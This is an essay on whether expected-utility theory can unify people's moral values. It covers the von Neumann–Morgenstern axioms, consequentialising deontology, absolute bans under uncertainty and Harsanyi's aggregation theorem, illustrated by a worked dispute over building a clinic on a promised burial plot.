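# Can Expected-Utility Maximisation Unify People's Moral Values? Aggregation, Bounded Rationality and Value Pluralism

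## What would it mean to unify people's moral values?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account in philosophy and economics of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It began as a theory about one person. Economists and philosophers have since applied it to groups whose members care about different things, hoping that if each person's moral view can be expressed in numbers, a group can settle its moral disagreements by something like arithmetic. A moral view here is a person's ranking of outcomes for everyone, as opposed to what is good for that person. How far this approach can succeed depends on what "unify" means, and a small invented dispute illustrates the different meanings.

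Ana and Ben live in a town without a clinic. The town owns one suitable plot of land, but years ago it promised to leave that plot as a burial ground. Ana thinks the town should build the clinic there anyway, because people now drive an hour for treatment and some come to harm on the way. Ben thinks the town must keep its promise. Neither is arguing from self-interest. Ben has a weak heart and would probably live longer with a clinic nearby, so his moral view conflicts with his welfare (how well his own life goes for him).

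A council officer then suggests a compromise: a small clinic in one corner of the plot, with the rest kept for graves. Ana ranks the full clinic first, the small clinic second and the untouched land last. Ben ranks them in reverse order.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and gambles, with higher numbers for those a person ranks higher. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0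 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The utilities must therefore represent how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order.

Most people would only be guessing if they tried to measure those distances directly, for example by rating a broken promise out of ten. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, derived them from choices between gambles. Suppose we give Ana's worst outcome, the untouched land, utility 0, and her best, the full clinic, utility 1. We then offer her a choice between the small clinic for certain and a gamble that has some chance of producing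 the full clinic and otherwise leaves the land untouched. We raise that chance until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 3/4, the gamble has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so the small clinic also has utility 0.75 for her.

Ben answers the same questions with his own best and worst outcomes. He would swap the small clinic for as little as a one-in-five chance of saving the whole plot, because he thinks half breaking a promise is nearly as bad as breaking it completely. The small clinic therefore has utility 0.2 for him.

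Finally, suppose the town could ask a court for permission to build the full clinic. The request has a 0.6 chance of success, and if the court refuses, the land stays untouched.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full clinic | 1 | 0 |
| Small clinic in one corner | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Land untouched | 0 | 1 |
| Court case (0.6 full clinic, 0.4 untouched) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Ana most wants the full clinic, but she should accept the small one rather than go to court. Ben should choose court over the compromise, even though he would probably lose. Knowing how each of them ranks the outcomes is not enough to reach these conclusions.

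### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

All this assumes that people ought to judge gambles by their average utility, which is a large assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) derived it from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's ranking. In plain words, and following the statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), they are these:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, gambles included, the person either ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
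- *Transitivity*: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: someone who ranks A at least as high as B keeps that order when A and B each become a prize in a lottery, with the same probability and the same alternative prize C.

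The theorem is that a ranking meets all four axioms if and only if it orders options by their expected utility under some utility function. Only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ana's 0, 0.75 and 1 could instead be 1, 4 and 5. The court case would then have an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, still below the 4 for the small clinic.

The proof builds the function roughly as the questions to Ana did. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a matching gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Independence allows each prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Multiplying out the probabilities then reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and a bigger chance is better. For Ana, an even chance of the small clinic or no clinic reduces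 to a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of the full clinic, and 3/8 is also the lottery's expected utility.

If Ana's choices meet the axioms, they are the ones someone calculating expected utilities would make, even if she does no calculation herself.

Philosophers dispute every axiom. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a person who ranks A below B, B below C and C below A trades A for B, then B for C, then pays a little to get A back, and can repeat the cycle until the money runs out. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. A sensible person probably does not need a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, though the same people would cross a road, at a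 slight risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar note.

The most stubborn counterexample is the one to independence that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the first of two choices, people can take $100 million for certain or a lottery with a 10% chance of $500 million, an 89% chance of $100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. In the second, they can take an 11% chance of $100 million or a 10% chance of $500 million, and many take the latter. Each choice seems reasonable, but no utility function fits both, because in each case the $100 million option has the higher expected utility exactly when 0.11 times the utility of $100 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $500 million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing. Leonard Savage, who built his own version of expected-utility theory, held that people who choose this way are making a mistake. Lara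 Buchak argues that they are not, and her more permissive theory adds a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk. Others save the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than simply getting nothing. John Broome worries that unrestricted redescription could excuse any choice, so he would allow it only where the difference between the outcomes justifies a preference.

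If preferences could be redescribed without restriction, then, the axioms would rule nothing out. A similar complaint is that one can describe even a man twitching at random as maximising a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, replies that this confuses what someone's preferences are with whether those preferences fit the axioms. It can be very hard to work out what someone prefers, but once the preferences are given, they do not automatically fit the axioms. For example, no assignment of numbers can represent the preferences of a person who prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies.

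### Why this is not utilitarianism

The word "utility" has changed meaning. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it to mean pleasure or happiness. Present-day decision theorists usually use it to mean a measure of preference. These preferences need not be selfish or have anything to do with happiness, so a parent who would die to save a child can still have a utility function.

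Utilitarianism is the moral view that the best option is the one with the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. It specifies what to rank outcomes by, whereas maximising expected utility is a consistency condition that a ranking can meet whatever its basis. Ben, in the table above, meets this condition but is not a utilitarian, because he puts a promise ahead of the health of the living. As Carlsmith puts it, the theory constrains how choices fit together but leaves people to decide for themselves what each thing is worth. Conversely, someone could rank all certain outcomes by total welfare and still fail to maximise expected utility, because they give extra weight to certainty when outcomes are in doubt, as Allais's subjects did.

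Getting from one to the other takes further premises. In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (1996), who defends utilitarianism, argues that people with no prior moral commitments would endorse whatever norms best satisfy everyone's goals. He grants that his case still needs a defence of expected-utility theory, of equal consideration for each person, and of interpersonal comparison, meaning judgements that something matters more to one person than something else does to another.

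Adding up the table shows why that last item is needed. The full clinic scores 1 + 0 = 1, the untouched land 0 + 1 = 1, and the small clinic 0.95, so the two extremes tie. Ana's same preferences could also be written as 5 for the full clinic, 4 for the small one and 1 for the untouched land. The totals then become 5, 4.2 and 2, and the full clinic wins although Ana hasn't changed her mind about anything. The totals mean nothing until someone fixes how Ana's unit compares with Ben's, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not do. Even with the units fixed, the sum would not be a utilitarian one, because the columns record what Ana and Ben think the town should do, not how well their lives go.

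### Format, verdict and convergence

People could unify their moral values in the sense of stating them in a common format. The table does this for Ana and Ben, but they disagree as sharply as before. The format is still useful because it shows, for instance, that the small clinic is a much better compromise for Ana than for Ben.

They could also reach a joint verdict, a single ranking or decision for the town that both accept even though each still thinks the other is mistaken. A vote of the townspeople or a coin toss would produce one. Combining several people's rankings into one is called aggregation. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the joint ranking must order the options by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

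Unifying people's values could also mean convergence, where people come to hold the same values. Ben might decide that the claims of the sick outweigh a promise about graves, or Ana might decide that breaking such promises harms a town's people more than a long drive does.

None of these guarantees the others. A vote can produce a joint verdict without the common format, because it needs no utilities. People who share values can also fail to agree on a verdict. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) recalled his 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on what the playgrounds were for, and neither seemed to be after the other's territory, but they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money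 between physical upkeep and play supervision. Simon's economics textbooks implied that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They could not, because nobody had any measure of it and their rough ideas of it were incompatible. The works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play together under adult guidance. This is a single case, and the agreement on aims is Simon's impression, but it shows that a dispute can look like a clash of values when its source is the limits of what people can work out.

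### Reasoning under limits

Simon called this kind of reasoning bounded rationality. His dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines it as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. Limits of time and memory count too. The ideal chooser of economic theory, by contrast, knows every option, can compute what follows from each, and can compare all the results on one consistent scale of utility.

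People without those powers need another way to choose, and Simon proposed one in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In his example, a person selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and hears offers one at a time. The seller takes the first offer above that threshold, without estimating the probability of every future offer or computing the best moment to sell. Simon later called taking the first option that is good enough "satisficing". The threshold, or aspiration level, can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. When Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, it cut the lines of play he had to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than a hundred.

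Satisficing has a side effect that matters for moral values: path dependence, where someone's final position depends on the order in which they encounter things, or on chance, and not only on the total evidence. If one buyer is willing to pay $16,000 for the house and another $25,000, a satisficing seller gets whichever price comes first.

In the house sale, the order affects only the choice, and the seller prefers the higher price throughout. But Simon noticed that experience can also change the pay-offs, since people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some. If experience can change moral values in a similar way, Ana might have held Ben's view had she spent her twenties tending graves, and Ben might have held hers after a year of driving a sick parent to a distant hospital. Neither would have needed to make a mistake in reasoning.

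## Can every moral view be written as a utility function?

The table in the first section gave numbers to Ben's view about promises, as if any moral conviction could have them. Many philosophers would object that a utility function measures how good an act's results are, whereas a duty to keep promises limits what people may do to get good results. Someone who believes in such duties is a deontologist. The opposing view, consequentialism, holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism is one version of consequentialism. To "consequentialise" a deontologist's theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism counts the same acts as right as the theory does.

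### Counting the broken promise as part of the outcome

Ben doesn't deny that a clinic would do good. Suppose he scores the treatment each option would provide, giving 10 points to the full clinic, 8 to the small one and 0 to building nothing. On those scores alone, he is recommending the worst option, building nothing.

Ben can maximise utility and still tell the town to keep its promise if he counts the broken promise as part of the outcome of building on the plot. Suppose he takes off 30 points for breaking the promise outright and 24 for building on just one corner of the plot. The full clinic then scores 10 − 30 = −20, the small clinic 8 − 24 = −16, and the untouched land 0. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, he can add 20 to each score and divide by 20, which gives the 0, 0.2 and 1 of the original table.

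In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier gave the general recipe, which is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory as part of the act's consequences. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Dreier's example, which is also about promise-breaking. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, connected expected value to the question of which moral theories can take this form. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that the recipe works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

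Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consequentializing*, describes a mechanical procedure that ranks the outcome of every act a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The procedure requires no independent view about which outcomes are good. But it works only if the theory's verdicts are consistent enough to form a ranking, and some theories' verdicts are not.

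### Views that resist

Brown works out exactly what the verdicts must be like. He sets uncertainty aside and considers an agent i choosing from a finite, non-empty set A of outcomes, where an outcome is a complete way the world might go. Rᵢ(A) is the set of outcomes in A that a theory permits i to bring about. The theory is consequentialist, on his definition, if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking such that Rᵢ(A) always contains all the top-ranked outcomes in A and nothing else. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

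- *Agent neutrality*: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Any two agents facing the same outcomes have the same permissions.
- *No moral dilemmas*: Rᵢ(A) is never empty. Something is always permissible.
- *Dominance*: if x and y are both in A and both in B, and x is in Rᵢ(A) but y is not, then y is not in Rᵢ(B). If y is wrong in one choice where x is right, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The main step of the proof builds the ranking from choices between two options. Let y rank at least as high as x whenever y is permissible in a choice between just those two. Suppose this ranking is not transitive, so that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z does not rank at least as high as x. Then z is wrong in a choice between x and z, so x must be permissible there, and by dominance z is also wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible in that three-way choice, dominance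 would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, which it isn't. So y is wrong too, and the same reasoning shows that x is wrong. All three options are therefore wrong, which means the theory has produced a dilemma.

Agent-relative duties fail the first condition. Suppose the town could stop two neighbouring towns from breaking similar promises, but only by breaking its own. If all that matters is how many promises are broken, the town should build, because two broken promises are worse than one. But Ben may well think that each town must keep its own word regardless. Then his town must choose the outcome in which the neighbours break their promises, while a neighbour facing the same two outcomes must choose the other.

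Consequentialisers usually reply that the ranking can differ from agent to agent. Brown answers that there is then no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. This matters a great deal for defending consequentialism, but less for putting people's values into numbers, because Ana and Ben had separate utility functions from the start. Ben can still rank the outcomes of his own town's decision, though the same ranking won't apply to the neighbours. Some philosophers also doubt that Brown draws the line in the right place. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontology has agent-neutral versions, and *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends an agent-neutral consequentialism that includes constraints on what each agent may do.

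Moral dilemmas are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the town had also promised the plot to a school, and Ben thinks breaking a promise is always wrong, even when the only alternative is breaking another. He would then judge every option wrong. But any utility function over a finite list of options gives at least one of them the highest number, and so makes at least one permissible. It can rank one broken promise as less bad than the other, but it can't represent Ben's view that both are wrong.

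Dreier responds that no plausible theory contains such dilemmas. Martin Peterson would instead allow a cyclical ranking, in which every option ranks below some other option, but no assignment of numbers can represent such a ranking, as in Carlsmith's example of puppies, flowers and mud. Brown himself finds dilemmas implausible and sees their exclusion as a point in favour of consequentialism.

Dominance excludes a moral rule similar to Simon's satisficing, on which an act is permissible if it produces at least 80% of the greatest total welfare available. When the options produce 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the 80 option is wrong and the 100 option is permissible. If an option producing 60 replaces the 120 option, the cut-off falls to 80 and the 80 option becomes permissible, even though the 100 option is still available. No fixed ranking can produce both results if the permissible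 options are always the top-ranked ones.

### Absolute bans and small risks

A view can meet all of Brown's conditions and still have no utility function, because a utility function must also rank gambles. Suppose Ben becomes stricter and holds that no benefit justifies any risk of breaking the promise. He ranks "land untouched and a new hospital bus" above "land untouched", and both far above "promise broken".

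Ben's ranking breaks the continuity axiom because, for him, no gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. He ranks any gamble with a chance of a broken promise, even one in a billion, below leaving the land alone. A gamble with no such chance is just the bus for certain, which he ranks above leaving the land alone.

Making the penalty enormous doesn't help. Suppose a broken promise scores −1,000, leaving the land untouched scores 1, and leaving it untouched and also having the bus scores 1.001. An expected-utility maximiser will risk breaking the promise to get the bus if the chance of breaking it is below about one in a million.

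One way to represent an absolute moral rule is to assign infinite disvalue to breaking it. In an example from *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. But as Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, a tiny chance of an infinitely bad outcome has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does the certainty of it, so the theory treats a remote risk the same as a deliberate violation. Another approach gives each option two scores, one for violations and one for everything else, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. This ranks the options, but it requires minimising the chance of a violation regardless of what else is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that even mundane acts carry some remote probability of violating a long-forgotten promise.

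A more workable ban would apply only when the probability of a violation passes some threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised a problem for this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. His moral theory tells him to kill deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing someone who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware. Then he may shoot each skier when each shot is judged separately. But the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so he may not shoot both.

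The deontologist could insist on judging each shot separately. In reply, Jackson and Smith suppose that the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. That is a single act with a 7.84% risk, so killing both would be permissible with two bullets but wrong with one. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose applying the threshold to each potential victim instead, and neither skier's risk exceeds 4%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer objects that, under this rule, it would be better to expose a crowd to risks just under the threshold, even if that guaranteed serious harm to someone, than to expose one person to a risk just over it.

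Thresholds also look arbitrary, since nothing seems to favour 5% over 4%. Tarsney has an answer for simple cases. In one, someone with tickets to a game vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. For this person, keeping a promise outranks any enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. If there is at least a 50% chance that the promise was made, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Painting is therefore the better choice, and showing this doesn't require multiplying infinite values. Below 50%, the argument doesn't show which choice is better. Tarsney concedes that a 50% threshold seems far too lax for a judge who may be sentencing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles.

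In the skiers case, Tarsney counts the single shot as two choices, since the marksman could have spared either man. But if the marksman can only kill both or neither, it is one choice and the ban applies. Whether he may kill both therefore depends on whether he could have killed just one, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive. Any absolutist will have to accept something similar. Suppose it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. A thousand independent acts like that will almost certainly kill someone, and on average they will kill ten innocent people while saving 10,000. An absolutist who accepts all thousand but forbids knowingly killing ten to save 10,000 has to explain at what point the permission ends.

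In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar argues instead that the central tenets of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off using expected utility. If each life saved counts as +1 and killing an innocent person as −200, shooting one skier has an expected utility of 10 − 0.04 × 200 = +2, and shooting both has +4, however many bullets it takes. This removes the conflict but also gives up the absolute ban, because killing one innocent person to save 201 others now comes out as right.

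An absolutist can avoid that by capping the value of saving lives. Suppose saving lives is never worth more than 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Then no rescue justifies a certain killing, but a large enough rescue can justify a risk of killing of just under 10%. This view satisfies continuity, so the axiom allows a ban on every certain violation and rules out only giving the ban absolute priority however small the risk of violating it.

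The cap also has strange effects. If saving ten people is worth 50, saving twenty is worth 75, and each skier shot subtracts 40, then shooting one skier scores 50 − 40 = +10 and shooting both scores 75 − 80 = −5. The theory is consistent, since it ranks all the options, with shooting exactly one skier at the top. But it implies that the marksman should not save the second ten people because the first ten have already been saved, and that is hard to defend to the second ten.

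### Is the format empty?

If Ben can subtract 30 points for a broken promise, someone else can subtract 30 for a clinic with a blue door. A format that accepts both may seem to have no content. "Maximise the good" comes close to meaning "do what is right" when "the good" is defined as whatever ranks the right acts highest.

Brown replies that the format does exclude some views, and the trouble with absolute bans adds to his list. The charge is therefore false if taken literally. But these exclusions all concern a view's structure, and a great many incompatible views have an acceptable structure. The rewriting also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to "Kantianise" utilitarianism by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Dreier concludes that such pairs of theories differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. W. D.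 Ross thought the order of explanation mattered, and that if breaking promises is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. This seems correct for Ben, since his 30 points record his conviction and showing them to Ana gives her no reason to share it.

Writing a moral view as a utility function still has practical uses. Lazar does it because, once a deontologist's verdicts about cases with certain outcomes are expressed as numbers, decision theory can extend them to cases with uncertain outcomes. For example, Ben's utility of 0.2 for the small clinic commits him to the court case even if the chance of a refusal is only 30%, so he would have to revise something if he turned the case down.

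This check only works if Ben doesn't redescribe the outcomes whenever he fails it. Sometimes he has good reason to. He might think that asking a court to release the town from its promise is a breach of faith even if the court refuses. Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum doubt for similar reasons that expected utility suits deontologists at all, since a reckless act that happens to harm nobody may still wrong the person it endangered. If "land untouched after a failed lawsuit" has utility 0.4 for Ben rather than 1, the expected utility of going to court drops to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and he should choose the small clinic. But this outcome can only follow a lawsuit, so he can't test its value by placing it in unrelated gambles. The axioms constrain him less with each outcome of this kind he adds.

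The numbers can also show where two people differ. Suppose Ana and Ben each give 10 points to the same full clinic on land that nobody has promised to anyone, and 0 to no clinic. Ana would choose the clinic on the burial plot over a gamble between the unpromised site and no clinic, unless the gamble gave the unpromised site more than an 80% chance. The burial plot clinic therefore scores 8 for her, and the broken promise lowers the score by 2. Ben would choose no clinic over a gamble between the two sites, unless the unpromised site had at least a two-thirds chance. The burial plot clinic therefore scores −20 for him, and the broken promise lowers the score by 30. That reduction is a fifth of the unpromised clinic's value for Ana and three times its value for Ben. Each figure is a ratio within one person's scale, so neither depends on how Ana's unit compares with Ben's.

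## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove?

Ana's and Ben's utilities are measured on separate scales, but the town council has to make a single decision about the plot. In 1955 Harsanyi showed that if a joint ranking is as consistent as each citizen's own ranking and never goes against a unanimous town, it must be based on adding up the citizens' utilities.

The theorem has three premises:

- *Individual rationality*: each person's ranking of the options, gambles included, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
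- *Collective rationality*: the joint ranking satisfies them too.
- *The Pareto principle*: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the joint ranking, and if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the joint ranking.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities in each gamble. Then, for people numbered 1 to n, there are weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every option x,

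joint utility of x = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

The constant is the same for every option, so it never affects the ranking.

### Where the addition comes from

Surprisingly, the theorem produces a sum even though none of its premises involves addition. A small example shows why. Let X be the full clinic, worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and let Y be the untouched land, worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Let Z be a mobile clinic that parks beside the plot two days a week, worth 0.5 to each of them.

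A coin toss between X and Y has an expected utility of 0.5 for both Ana and Ben. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and Z, and by the Pareto principle the council must be too. Since the council also maximises expected utility, its utility for Z must be exactly halfway between its utilities for X and Y. The council is free to choose those two utilities, but if it gives X 0.7 and Y 0.3, it must give Z 0.5. Multiplying Ana's utility by 0.7 and Ben's by 0.3 and adding the results gives the council's utility for each of the three options.

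Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the two-person theorem in much the same way. Write (a, b) for an outcome worth a to Ana and b to Ben, and W for the council's utility, with W(0, 0) set at 0. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. In both, Ana has an even chance of a or 0 and Ben has an even chance of b or 0, so neither of them minds which toss the council uses. The council must therefore be indifferent as well, which means that

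W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

This is why the two people's terms are added. If a is between 0 and 1, both people are indifferent between (a, 0) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), where W(1, 0) is Ana's weight. The same reasoning gives Ben's weight, so the joint utility is Ana's weight times a plus Ben's weight times b.

This proof assumes that any utility for Ana can occur together with any utility for Ben. Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, which he made explicit only in 1992, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. The assumption is doubtful in a moral dispute, since no outcome gives both Ana and Ben everything they want.

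The theorem doesn't need it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, write the utilities in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each option, and add a row of 1s to allow for the constant. In their example, option d's column equals a's plus b's minus c's. Everyone is then indifferent between a coin toss over a and b and a coin toss over c and d. The joint ranking must be indifferent too, so the joint utilities of a, b and c determine that of d. Peitler and Schlag set d aside and repeat this until no remaining column is a combination of the others. Whatever the joint utilities of the remaining options are, some weighted sum of the rows then matches them, and the same weighted sum also gives the joint utilities of the options set aside. In the town's case, Z is the option to set aside.

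### What the weights can be

The proof in the grid uses only the indifference part of the Pareto principle, as Harsanyi did in 1955. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin point out that the weights may then be negative. Suppose the mobile clinic is replaced with the small clinic from the original table, worth 0.75 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben. Suppose also that the council favours compromise, so it gives the small clinic a utility of 1 and both extremes 0. The council's utility is still a weighted sum: −20 times Ana's plus −20 times Ben's plus 20. For the small clinic, that is −15 − 4 + 20 = 1. The formula works only because its negative weights count each person's satisfaction against an option.

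The rest of the Pareto principle rules this out. Consider a gamble with a 78% chance of the full clinic and a 22% chance of leaving the land untouched. Its expected utility is 0.78 for Ana and 0.22 for Ben, so both prefer it to the small clinic, and the Pareto principle requires the council to prefer it too. But a council that maximises expected utility and ranks the small clinic above both extremes must also rank it above every gamble between them. Given Ana's and Ben's utilities, no council that meets Harsanyi's premises can put the small clinic first. Anyone who thinks the council could reasonably choose it has to reject one of the premises.

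The premises don't determine how much Ana should count relative to Ben. A stronger Pareto principle, on which an option is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, makes every weight positive. Equal weights need a further premise of impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version is that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This premise presupposes that Ana's level can be compared with Ben's, and the theorem provides no way to compare them.

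The weights also hold only for one fixed set of rankings. If Ben changed his mind about the graves, the council's new ranking would again be a weighted sum, but his weight could be half what it was. D'Aspremont and Mongin report that Amartya Sen considered this a serious gap, since utilitarians don't let a person's weight depend on what that person wants. D'Aspremont and Mongin close the gap with further axioms that apply across different sets of utilities.

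### A fair coin

If the council gives Ana and Ben equal weight, the full clinic and the untouched land count as equally good, and a coin toss between them is as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this kind of result in 1967. A toss would give each person a fair chance, which seems better than handing the decision to one of them.

Diamond rejects the independence axiom for the joint ranking. McCarthy explains in *Probability in Ethics* that if X and Y are equally good, independence allows the council to replace Y with X as a prize in the toss without making the toss better or worse. The toss then produces X whichever way the coin lands. Diamond therefore has to give up independence to hold that the original toss is better than X.

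McCarthy pairs this with a case from Roger Myerson, adapted here to two patients. One coin toss will cure both patients or neither, and another will cure exactly one. Each patient has an even chance of a cure either way, so the Pareto principle implies that the tosses are equally good. People who value equality will prefer the first toss because it gives both patients the same outcome, so they must give up the Pareto principle for gambles.

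Diamond cares about the chances people have before the coin lands, which economists call an *ex ante* view, whereas the egalitarian in Myerson's case cares about how people are placed after it lands, which is an *ex post* view. Harsanyi's premises combine elements of both. The Pareto principle for gambles concerns each person's prospects beforehand, while an expected-utility ranking is based on the average value of each gamble's results.

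Valuing fair chances for their own sake has an awkward consequence. Suppose the council tosses the coin and gets the full clinic. It now faces X for certain, and if it thinks a toss is better than X, it should toss again and go on tossing for ever. Diamond's supporters can reply that Ben has already had his chance and isn't owed another. But that reply makes the value of building the clinic depend on whether a toss came first.

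Defenders of expected utility can accept that dependence by treating "full clinic after a fair toss" and "full clinic by decree" as different outcomes. If losing fairly is worth 0.1 to whoever loses, rather than 0, the toss beats either decree by 1.1 to 1, and Harsanyi's formula still holds. The drawback, as with Ben's failed lawsuit, is that the axioms constrain the council less.

The *ex post* objection is harder to accommodate. Suppose the mobile clinic is worth 0.49 to each person rather than 0.5. Both now slightly prefer the toss. But a council that values equality might rank the mobile clinic above both the full clinic and the untouched land. It then knows before tossing that it will regret the result, however the coin lands. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have argued against the *ex ante* Pareto principle on the ground that we should decide as we would with full information, which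 for this council means always choosing the mobile clinic. A defender of the Pareto principle will ask whom that choice benefits, since Ana and Ben both prefer the toss. The disagreement is about whether equality can make an outcome better when everyone affected would give it up for a better chance, and the theorem assumes that it can't.

### Are the utilities amounts of welfare?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism. It does so only if the individual rankings concern what is good for each person and the utilities measure how much welfare each person has. Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and Weymark (1991) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

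Suppose welfare comes in units, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A life with 5 units for certain has a utility of about 2.24. An even chance of 10 units or none has the same expected welfare, but an expected utility of about 1.58. Now compare a society in which two people have 5 units each with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total welfare is 10 in both, but total utility is about 4.47 in the equal society and 3.16 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula favours equality. All of Harsanyi's premises hold in this example, yet the result is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

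To get utilitarianism, one also has to assume that a gamble is better for someone exactly when its expected welfare is higher. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. He admits that it is implausible at first sight, since it implies that a decent life for certain is no better than an even chance of doubling its welfare or losing all of it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. They argue that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require everyone's utility function to reflect the same attitude to risk, and that risk neutrality is the least arbitrary choice. This argument seems weak to me only if one already has a reason to favour caution, as many people do.

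Broome and Greaves both have a deeper reply, that welfare may have no amounts for utility to mismeasure. Broome proposes using Bernoulli's hypothesis to define those amounts. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues that words such as "well-being" never referred to one definite quantity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain her point with boxes. We can easily tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. If "twice as well off" is similarly unsettled, we are free to define it by utilities, and total utility is then total welfare.

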